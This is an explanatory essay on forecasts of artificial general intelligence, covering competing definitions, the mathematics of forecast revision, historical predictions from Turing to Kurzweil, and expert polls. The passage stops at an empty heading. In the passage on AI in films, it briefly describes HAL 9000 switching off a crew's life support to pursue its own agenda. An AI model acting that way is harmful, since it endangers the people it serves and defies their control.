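# Forecasts that put AGI about 25 years away, and how they have been revised

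## What a 25-year forecast of AGI claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. Building it has been a central aim of AI research since the field began at a 1956 Dartmouth College workshop, and researchers have forecast its arrival for about as long. Many have put it a few decades away. Some of those dates have passed, while others fall in the 2040s or later, and several of the people who gave these later dates have since changed their minds.

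Two forecasters who both say AGI is 25 years away may mean different things by "AGI". They may also differ in how sure they are. One may be nearly certain of the date, while the other would not be surprised if it took five years or eighty.

### AI in films and AI in forecasts

Most people know AGI from films. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spacecraft, talks with the crew and turns off their life support to pursue its own agenda. Data, in *Star Trek*, is an android who serves as a ship's officer. Samantha, in *Her* (2013), is a voice assistant that develops through its conversations and falls in love with a human. Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, counts consciousness, self-direction and emotion among the standard tropes. The characters are also all single systems that learn as they go, and many have a body.

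AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) polled 2,778 AI researchers, mainly about when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist. HLMI exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The remaining tasks include plumbing and surgery, so HLMI requires capable robots. It does not require a single machine that does everything, or a machine with desires. Earlier polls by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for an easier target, machines that do most human professions as well as a typical person.

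AI Impacts asked other respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Each occupation could have a different machine.

"Transformative AI" is a different kind of target because it is defined by its effects, whatever its abilities. Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined it in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A large set of narrow programs could meet this definition. Forecasters often translate it into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND.

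Other forecasters leave physical work out of their definitions. Davidson's 2021 report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the human's cost. A collection of narrower systems working together counts. Such software might be able to design a kitchen but not install one, a distinction that matters a good deal if robotics advances more slowly than software.

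| Target | Physical work required? | Single system required? | Own aims required? | Actual use required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as films show it | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HLMI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Full automation of labor | Yes | No | No | No |
| Transformative AI | Not specified | No | No | Yes |
| Davidson's AGI | No | No | No | No |

Some definitions keep a trait of fictional AI. Sarma and colleagues describe one, "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), that includes the ability to adapt to new situations and learn new skills, though only for cognitive work. Another centers on systems that form and pursue complex goals without a human specifying the method. None of the definitions above includes consciousness or emotion, which is sensible for forecasters because there is no agreed test for either.

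Task-based definitions are also harder to change after machines meet them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reminded Stone that in the early 1990s many experts thought grandmaster chess would require humanlike intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by brute-force search, people changed their idea of intelligence.

### What AI can do and what people use it for

Forecasters have to choose whether to predict when a machine could be built or when it will be put to work. AI Impacts attached the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" to its HLMI question, so a single working system in one laboratory would count even if nobody bought it. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as also requiring economic deployment, but the survey's wording for that question, "machines could be built", concerns feasibility too. The wording still matters a great deal,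 since the 2023 respondents' combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labor.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the dates when a capability first exists, when it is in widely used products, and when it measurably affects things like productivity and jobs. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so that delay may be a poor guide to AI. Because the dates can be far apart, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

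### A forecast is a spread of years

A careful forecaster spreads their probability over many years instead of naming one. The usual summary is the median, the year by which they give AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The horizon is the number of years from the date of the forecast to the median, and a revision is a change in the median. If a forecaster's median was 2025 in the year 2000 and is 2050 in the year 2025, they have revised it by 25 years, but their horizon is still 25 years.

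A median doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so it helps to also ask by what year they think AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and by what year a 90% chance. Suppose two people both have a median of 2050. The first gives a 10% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2055, while the second gives a 10% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2110. If AGI arrives in 2032, the first forecast will have been badly wrong, but the date will be within the second forecast's range. The second person also has reason to prepare now, because they see a 10% chance of AGI by 2030.

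Some forecasts have no useful median. Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with some probability that AGI is impossible. If a forecast gives more than a 10% chance that AGI never arrives, there is no year by which it considers AGI 90% likely.

The median is also easy to confuse with the most likely single year, which is earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects press reports about the forecasters behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The reports had compared their old most likely year with their new median, which made their views seem to have changed more than they had.

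### Why the wait can stay at 25 years

Critics of AI forecasting often point out that AGI always seems to be 25 years away. This can be a sign of bad reasoning, but it doesn't have to be.

Suppose that in every year AGI has the same chance h of arriving, provided it has not arrived already. The probability of still waiting after T years is then about e^(−hT). The median wait is the T that makes this one half, so

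T = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.69 / h.

If h is 2.8% a year, T is 24.8 years. The formula doesn't include the calendar date, so a person who held this view in 1960 would have given a median of 1985, in 1985 would have said 2010, and in 2010 would have said 2035, without making a logical error. The next year is always the single most likely one for AGI to arrive, but the spread is very wide. Counting from 2026, the 10% year is about 2030, the median about 2051, and the 90% year about 2108.

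The years without AGI are still evidence about h. If h had been 2.8% a year from 1956, the probability of reaching 2021 without AGI would have been about 16%. An outcome with that probability is fairly ordinary, but it should make a forecaster wonder whether h is lower.

Davidson's model builds in this doubt by treating the yearly chance of AGI as constant but unknown. The classic way to estimate such a chance is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 65 years without AGI, it gives 1/67, or about 1.5%, for the next year. But the rule starts too high. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that at the time of Dartmouth it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson therefore started from a much lower chance, between 1/1000 and 1/100, based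 on how often comparable technologies have succeeded.

In Epoch AI's example, a forecaster starts with a 1/100 estimate of the chance of success in the next year and lowers it to 1/200 after 100 years of failure. The median wait roughly doubles, from 100 years to 200. In this version of the model, each year without success therefore makes the median wait about one year longer and the median date about two years later.

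Someone whose only evidence is that time has passed without AGI should therefore raise their estimate above 25 years. Someone who has a fixed amount of work in mind, and sees it getting done on schedule, should lower their estimate by a year each year. A steady 25 makes sense for someone who is confident of the yearly chance of AGI, or who keeps getting good news about progress that roughly offsets the effect of time passing without it. It would also come from someone who picks a comfortable distance each time. Sarma and colleagues call this "moving horizon" bias, and warn that the evidence for it rests on a small dataset. Telling these cases apart requires looking at how the forecaster got the number.

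Calendar years may also be the wrong measure of progress toward AGI. Davidson tried replacing them with growth in research effort or in the computing power used to build the largest systems. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8% with research effort and to 15% with computing power, because he expected both to grow quickly. If investment drives progress, the chance of AGI per year rises during an investment boom, and the forecast horizon should shrink.

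### Why revisions should not be predictable

A forecast should already account for what the forecaster expects to learn on average. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance by 2040 and knows that next year's news will move this to either 50% or 20%. If q is the chance of the rise, then 50q + 20(1 − q) has to equal 30, so q is one third. If the forecaster thought the rise and the fall equally likely, next year's figure would average 35%, and they should already be saying 35%.

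The rule is about the average revision, though people often misstate it as a rule about direction. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the case of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. Their confidence will almost certainly rise by one point, but it has a 1% chance of falling to zero, so the expected change is zero. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes the same point with a person who starts at 20% and consults an oracle. They should expect an 80% chance of ending at 0% and a 20% chance of ending at 100%.

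This resolves an apparent conflict with the constant-chance model. A forecaster who puts h, the yearly chance of AGI, at 2.8% and gives 50% by a certain date will give about 48.6% for the same date after one more year without AGI. The forecaster can predict this drop with 97% confidence. The drop is still legitimate because it is offset by the roughly 3% chance that AGI arrives and the figure jumps to 100%. The model also implies that the median year moves one year later with each year that passes without AGI. If it moved three years later every year, that would need some other explanation.

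Carlsmith also shows that a person should give at most a 1/x chance to their probability for an event ever rising to x times its current value. Someone who puts 10% on AGI by 2035 should see at most a one-in-two chance of ever raising that estimate to 20%, and at most a one-in-five chance of ever raising it to 50%. A skeptic who can easily imagine changing their mind after seeing the next few models is probably too skeptical now.

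Statisticians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale, and have built tests around it. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) uses the idea to diagnose forecasts that evolve in the wrong way. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* starts from the related fact that, on average, a sound forecaster's beliefs should move only as much as their uncertainty falls. The 2040 example fits this rule. If movement is the squared change in probability and uncertainty is p(1 − p), the expected movement is 0.02, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.21 to an average of 0.19. A forecaster who swings between 20% and 50% every few months without becoming surer is reacting to noise.

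Real forecasters tend to make the opposite mistake and take in news too slowly. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found revisions following earlier ones in the same direction in 50 of 51 tests. AGI forecasters may well do the same, so a run of revisions toward earlier dates is some reason to suspect that the most recent forecast is still too late. This evidence is weak when many forecasters revise together, since they are mostly reacting to the same few events.

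### Judging a forecast before its date

Waiting until the forecast date may not show whether the forecast was right. A forecaster with a median of 2050 gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving after 2050, so its absence that year would hardly refute them. People may also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. A commenter on the essay *Broad Timelines* noted that people have already argued for years over whether it is here. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Stone that because AI's abilities develop so unevenly, there might never be a moment when it becomes AGI.

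A forecaster's intermediate predictions can be checked much sooner. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) compared events with the predictions in *AI 2027* and found that progress was about 70–90% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a step predicted to take two years would take between 2.2 and 2.9 years. This is a real test because the predictions were specific and made before the events. But it covers only the early part of the path, and a forecaster can be right about the next two years of software and wrong about what follows. A missed step is also weak evidence against a forecast that never depended on it.

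The direction of the revisions can also be compared with the benchmarks above. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, the forecast date should move one year later with each year that passes. A long run of large revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster has been slow to update.

The reasons for a revision are probably its most informative part. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists one forecaster's revisions by date. The median was 2031 in April 2025. It moved to 2033 in July, after corrections to the group's model and evidence of "downlift" (AI tools slowing down the people who use them), and to 2035 in November, on early results from a new model. Unlike the evidence of downlift, the corrections concerned the forecaster's method rather than the world, so they are a reason to trust the old figure less but don't show that AI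 had slowed. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 may have needed a similar correction. He put it at 5% in 2021 and more than doubled it soon afterwards. He allows that new evidence may have justified the change, but suspects that the first number was simply wrong, and thinks it better to say so than to defend it for the sake of consistency.

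## Early forecasts, from 1950 to 2005, and the study that collected them

Most forecasts of human-level AI from the 1950s and 1960s gave dates that have now passed. The best-known ones were far too early, although some claimed less than people remember. They also seem to have been more optimistic than the field as a whole, judging by a 1972 poll of computer scientists.

### Turing's forecast for 2000

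Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with room for a billion binary digits would play well enough that the average interrogator would be right at most 70% of the time after five minutes, a much lower bar than AGI.

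Turing supported the forecast with an estimate of the program's size. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he guessed that the game would need no more than 10⁹. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the program if they threw nothing away (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion). He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it.

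By 2000 an ordinary desktop computer had about a billion bits of memory, as Turing had forecast, but nobody had a program that could play the game that well. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, reported that interrogators in five-minute tests picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late, by a method closer to training his child machine than to having sixty programmers write the program.

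### Simon, Minsky and Good

The researchers who founded the field in the 1950s had more ambitious goals and predicted shorter timelines. In a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) found many of their forecasts and read them in context, which changes the meaning of several.

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines could, "within twenty years," do "any work that a man can do." People often date this line to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, so its deadline was either 1980 or 1985, depending on which date is used. He added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning that it would still make economic sense to give them the work in which machines had the smallest lead. He expected these jobs to include operating earth-moving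 equipment and other work in rough surroundings, along with face-to-face service.

Muehlhauser doubts for this reason that Simon was forecasting anything like HLMI. The context makes the forecast less extravagant, since HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers as well as better. But the forecast was still wrong, because Simon's claim about what would be technically possible covered all work, and in 1985 no machine could clean a house or manage a company.

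Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved." He based this on what programs had begun to do, such as learning to play games, handling non-numerical mathematics and dealing with ordinary language. In the 1990s, a generation later, a computer beat the world chess champion, but no program could hold an open conversation or reliably recognize the objects in a kitchen.

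Minsky probably never made his most famous forecast, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. The journalist Brad Darrach attributed it to him in *Life* magazine in 1970, but Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach's article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot was nearly ready to explore the Moon, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that his view at the time had been closer to that of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, who thought it would take anywhere from four or five years to several hundred. Muehlhauser notes that Minsky may have misremembered.

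I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, is the most useful of the early forecasters because he made several dated forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2," which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. He was assuming that it would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He expected an explosion of progress to follow, because such a machine could design a better one.

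In 1962 he predicted the explosion for 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms. The hard part would therefore be building something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a baby would cost many times more, and matching a baby Newton only slightly more than that.

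Good became more cautious as the decade went on. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an "ultraintelligent machine," one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would exist by 2000. In 1970 he gave 1994, plus or minus ten years. Between 1962 and 1970 his central date moved 16 years later, or two years for each year that passed. In Epoch AI's example, a forecaster who learns only from the lack of success revises at the same rate. The size of Good's revision was therefore reasonable, and the weakness was in his first date, which he had offered as a guess.

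Chess explains some of the early optimism. According to histories that Muehlhauser quotes, the first researchers believed that whoever understood great chess would have understood the core of human thought. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, explained what they had missed. A chess amateur can see that grandmaster chess is deep, but nobody is an amateur at finding their way around a room and handling objects, and these skills seem simple because everybody has practiced them for most of their waking life. Michie thought it much harder for a machine to go to the tobacconist's and back than to guide a spacecraft to the Moon and back, because the stairs might be blocked or the door locked.

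### Michie's poll of 1972

Donald Michie, another Bletchley Park codebreaker, directed the machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh. In 1972 he polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. One question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves open whether Michie ran the poll himself. In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, Powell (2023) found from archives that Michie had already tried the same questionnaire in June 1972, at a small conference on the social effects of machine intelligence.

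About 27% of respondents expected such a system within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years (the total is 101% because of rounding). Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers and puts the median at 50 years, or 2022.

The median is rough because the form seems to have offered only five answers, with none between 20 and 50 years, so somebody who expected to wait 35 years may have rounded up. If the middle group's views were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median was about 42 years, or 2014. Either way, these scientists expected to wait about twice as long as Simon or Good.

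The 27% had been proved wrong by 1992 and the 32% by 2022. The 42% who answered "more than 50 years" may still be right, but they can't get much credit yet, because that answer covers any date from 2023 on, as well as never, and the form had no question about confidence. Michie warned that "an objective basis is lacking at present" for such forecasts and that he could only record samples of opinion.

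### Forecasts from computing power

Published forecasts of human-level AI almost stopped after this. Researchers had learned how hard the problem was, and the investment boom of the early 1980s was mostly in "expert systems," programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. In the main collection of published forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three made between 1971 and 1992. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match the human brain.

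Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by starting with the retina, which detects edges and motion as robot vision programs do. He took the amount of computing those programs needed and scaled it up to the size of the brain. This gave about 10¹³ calculations a second in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and about 10¹⁴ in a 1998 article. He then used the trend in computer prices to estimate when people could afford such a machine. In the book, he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In 1998 he expected cheap machines to be powerful enough in the 2020s.

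This part of the forecast has been fairly accurate. In 2003, Virginia Tech built a supercomputer for roughly $5 million that ran at about 10¹³ operations a second. By 2022, a graphics card costing about $1,600 came close to 10¹⁴.

One reason for the success is that exponential growth forgives large errors. If computing power per dollar doubles every D years, an estimate of the brain that is wrong by a factor of k moves the date by only

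D × log₂ k.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, estimated in 1999 that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that difference moves the forecast date by only about 11 and a half years. Forecasters who know very little about the brain can therefore agree on roughly when computers will match it.

Forecasts based on computing power also have to explain why human-level AI should follow from it. A computer as powerful as the brain does nothing intelligent without the right program. The desktop computers of 2000, for example, had the memory Turing specified but could not play his imitation game. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) call the usual argument "Moore's law hence AI." Moore's law is the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double every couple of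 years.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind," which is progress that comes from a known kind of work and money, from insight. People can forecast grind fairly well. Moore's law is an extreme case, because it seemed to depend on little more than a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe. Insights are much harder to predict. For example, the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, was still unproved when they wrote in 2012, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve such a problem. A forecast from computing power only works if reaching AI is a matter of grind, and they found that many forecasters had not made the case that it is.

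Moravec did allow some time for software. In his book *Robot* (1998), he forecast robots with human-level reasoning around 2040, well after he expected the hardware to be ready. That forecast is still open. He expected several simpler generations first, starting with general-purpose robots around 2010, but the household robots on sale that year were mostly vacuum cleaners.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He relied mainly on the trend in hardware, but also counted other routes, such as direct links between brains and computers. No superhuman intelligence of the kind he meant existed by 2023, so the thirty-year date failed. He had also written that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and that range still has a few years left. A forecast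 about means is hard to score, because a defender could say that the means existed in 2023 and nobody had finished using them.

Kurzweil had a more definite answer to the software problem, which was to copy the brain. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), in his 2005 book he extrapolated several technologies until they allowed the emulation of a human brain, which gave AGI in about 2029. Armstrong and Sotala think brain emulation is one of the few routes for which forecasters have made a convincing case that sustained effort is enough, without new insights. The language models that now do so well at Turing's game learned from text and didn't require scanning a brain, so if Kurzweil's date turns out to be right, it will be partly for reasons he didn't give.

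Kurzweil has kept to his date of 2029, which was 30 years away when he gave it in 1999, 24 years away in 2005, and is now about three years away. His preferred measure is a much harder version of the Turing test than Turing's five-minute one. A $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires interviews lasting hours, so the 2025 result would not settle the bet.

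Others have since tried to address the gap between hardware and software more explicitly. The fullest attempt is Ajeya Cotra's estimate, which is based on the computing power of the brain.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 forecasts

The claim that AI is always about 20 years away gets much of its authority from the study by Armstrong and Sotala. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

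Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. He had to judge whether some statements were ranges. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later reanalysis, points out that "AI in about 100 years" and "AI within about 100 years" could end up 50 years apart under this method, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. The method could also turn "within 40 years" into 20 years.

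The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. The most common range was 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made, with 34 of the 95 forecasts (36%). Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the forecasts as expert and 33 as non-expert, and found that 34% of the expert forecasts and 39% of the non-expert ones fell in this range. The overall spread of time ranges looked almost identical in the two groups and in the 15 forecasts that had already failed, and they concluded that expertise added nothing.

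They had expected something like this from research on expert judgment. Experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, but someone forecasting the first human-level AI gets no feedback for decades. That is still a good reason to doubt such forecasts, whatever the data show.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law," which Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, named in 2007 after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts. Only 12 of these, or 22%, put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is not much more than the 17% or so that would fall in this range by chance if forecasts were spread evenly over the 60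 years centered on the expected death.

AI Impacts also tested the Maes-Garreau law by correlating forecasters' ages with their predicted waits. If people fit their forecasts to their own lifespans, older people should predict shorter waits, and the correlation should be strongly negative. It was −0.017, which is practically zero, so this collection does not support the law.

### The missing column of experts

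The finding about experts was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. It did have one for how each person had reached their forecast, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries. Exactly 62 forecasts had that entry, the same as the supposed number of experts.

The label applied to experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition, and to non-experts who relied on what experts had said. An AI researcher who used a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Moravec, Good, Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was classed as a non-expert, while the experts included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake and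 pointed out that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, so the labels partly reflected expertise. But the groups were too mixed to show that experts and non-experts make similar forecasts. Armstrong then re-sorted the forecasts by the forecaster's field. The table combines his results with AI Impacts' median dates for forecasts made since 2000. "AGI researchers" are people working specifically toward general AI, who were then a small group outside mainstream AI research.

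| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

About half of the forecasts by AGI researchers and futurists were 10 to 25 years ahead, while other AI researchers were almost as likely to name a date more than 75 years away. However, the last column is based on only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others.

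Nine years after Grace's post corrected the original finding, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still reported that expert predictions are indistinguishable from those of non-experts. The paper's advice to be cautious about any particular timeline doesn't depend on that finding, because forecasters do disagree widely.

### Who gets into the collection

A collection of published forecasts leaves out people who never published one, and MIRI acknowledged that people who thought AI was close were more likely to make public predictions. Two skeptics of the 1960s, for example, didn't name a year, so neither could add a long forecast to the data. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future," if they ever came. When Minsky made optimistic bets about computers at a 1961 panel, John Pierce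 of Bell Labs asked whether he would live long enough to see them settled.

The search may have added to the problem. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts left after AI Impacts cleaned up the collection, and found that 46 came from three sources. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. One of those futurists had co-founded MIRI, which paid for the search, and most of the interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. A search by people in mainstream machine learning might have found quite different forecasts.

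AI Impacts estimated the size of the bias by comparing the published forecasts with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave median dates roughly a decade later, although only about half of them differed much from the published forecasts. AI Impacts had also removed duplicates, survey results that had been counted as single forecasts, and repeated forecasts by the same person less than ten years apart. These changes cut the collection from 95 forecasts to 65 but left the median of Armstrong's dates at 2030. The choice of people seems to affect the median more than the errors in the spreadsheet do.

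### How much of "AI is always 20 years away" survives

The saying is roughly true of people who publish a date, if "20 years" is changed to "30 years". In AI Impacts' version of the collection, the median forecast was 30 years ahead. Forecasts made before and after 2000 had a similar spread, and the share expecting AI within any given number of years never differed between the two groups by more than about 15 percentage points. But most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, so they are a weak test of whether AI has "always" seemed that far away.

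AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why the resemblance between failed forecasts and the rest is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person forecasts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2011, six of the twelve forecasts have failed. Half of those six were 10-year forecasts, although only a third of all the forecasts were. Short forecasts fail first, so if forecasters' habits stay the same, the failed forecasts should tend to be shorter than the whole collection. Armstrong and Sotala found that they looked the same, which suggests, if anything, that forecasters' habits had changed.

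The saying also fits the early history badly. The six forecasts from before 1980 in the cleaned-up collection all put AGI less than 30 years away. If early forecasters had been like later ones, the chance of all six being that short would have been (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. So the first public forecasts were unusually optimistic. But Michie's poll had ten times as many respondents as there were early forecasts, and its median was the third longest of the eleven surveys that AI Impacts compared. Grace observes that researchers evidently didn't just say "twenty years" every year after Dartmouth.

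Sound reasoning can also produce forecasts that stay the same number of years away, so a better test is to compare each person's forecasts over time. The collection has little evidence on this. Good moved his date two years later for every year that passed, while Kurzweil has not changed his.

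## Expert polls of the 2010s: "more than 25 years"

A poll can reach people who would never publish a forecast, so it avoids the main weakness of the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used. But its result depends on whom the pollsters invite, who replies, and which answers the form allows. In 2016, each side of a public argument about whether AI is dangerous had its own poll of AI experts, although the two polls' results were compatible.

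### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

For his book *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines far more intelligent than people, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wanted to know what AI experts expected. He and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they remarked that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when one asks. They wanted to record what experts believed, and did not present the results as a well-founded prediction.

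Their form used the easier version of HLMI, which only has to match a typical person in "most human professions." Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and give the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist. They could pick any year up to 5000, or "never." Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most professions," which could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. Software that could do hundreds of specialized office jobs but couldn't drive or stock shelves might meet the first definition but not the second.

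They invited four groups. The first had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organized. Most of its members did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy. The second had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford in December 2012, and most of them did technical work. The third was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers. The fourth was the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

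| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

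The dates are medians of the respondents' answers. The combined horizon was about 27 years, close to the cliché Müller and Bostrom had mentioned, while the most cited authors had a horizon of 37 years. The 10% date has passed without HLMI, as a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance should have expected. The other two dates are still in the future.

These medians leave out respondents who ticked "never." Only seven did so for the 50% question, which makes little difference, but 28 did for the 90% question. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median of all 170 respondents falls about 60% of the way through the 142 named years, ordered from earliest to latest. With the "never" answers included, the median for a 90% chance is therefore probably later than 2075.

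### How the choice of groups affects the result

The combined median had to lie between the lowest and highest group medians. It equals the lowest, the AGI group's 2040, because that group supplied 42% of the replies. Its members had come to a conference about building AGI, so they were more likely than other researchers to think it achievable. The most cited authors supplied only 17%. Müller and Bostrom's summary, a 50% chance "around 2040-2050," describes the data better than the single year.

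Response rates are a second possible source of bias. They were highest in the two groups that had met the organizers, and people who think the question is silly may not answer it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI who had given a keynote at the 2011 conference, refused because he thought that even formulating such a questionnaire was biased. To measure this effect, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. One, from a participant in the philosophy conference, gave a 50% date decades later than that group's median. The other two, from highly cited authors, gave dates averaging about 2025, some 25 years earlier than their peers' dates.

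Müller and Bostrom found no sign that people who hadn't answered at first expected HLMI later, but the three replies they got from this group are too few to show much. About 15 of the 100 most cited authors gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2050, and 71 didn't reply to the first invitation.

An earlier vote, with a different audience and a different question, produced a very different answer. In 2006, the organizers of a Dartmouth conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never." The audience included many prominent AI researchers, including all the living participants in the 1956 workshop. But "every other aspect" might include emotion or consciousness, so a person could answer "never" and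 still expect machines to do most jobs by 2050.

Müller and Bostrom suggested repeating their questionnaire to see how opinion changed. AI Impacts took up the idea of repeated polling with a series of larger surveys that began in 2016 and used a stricter definition of HLMI.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

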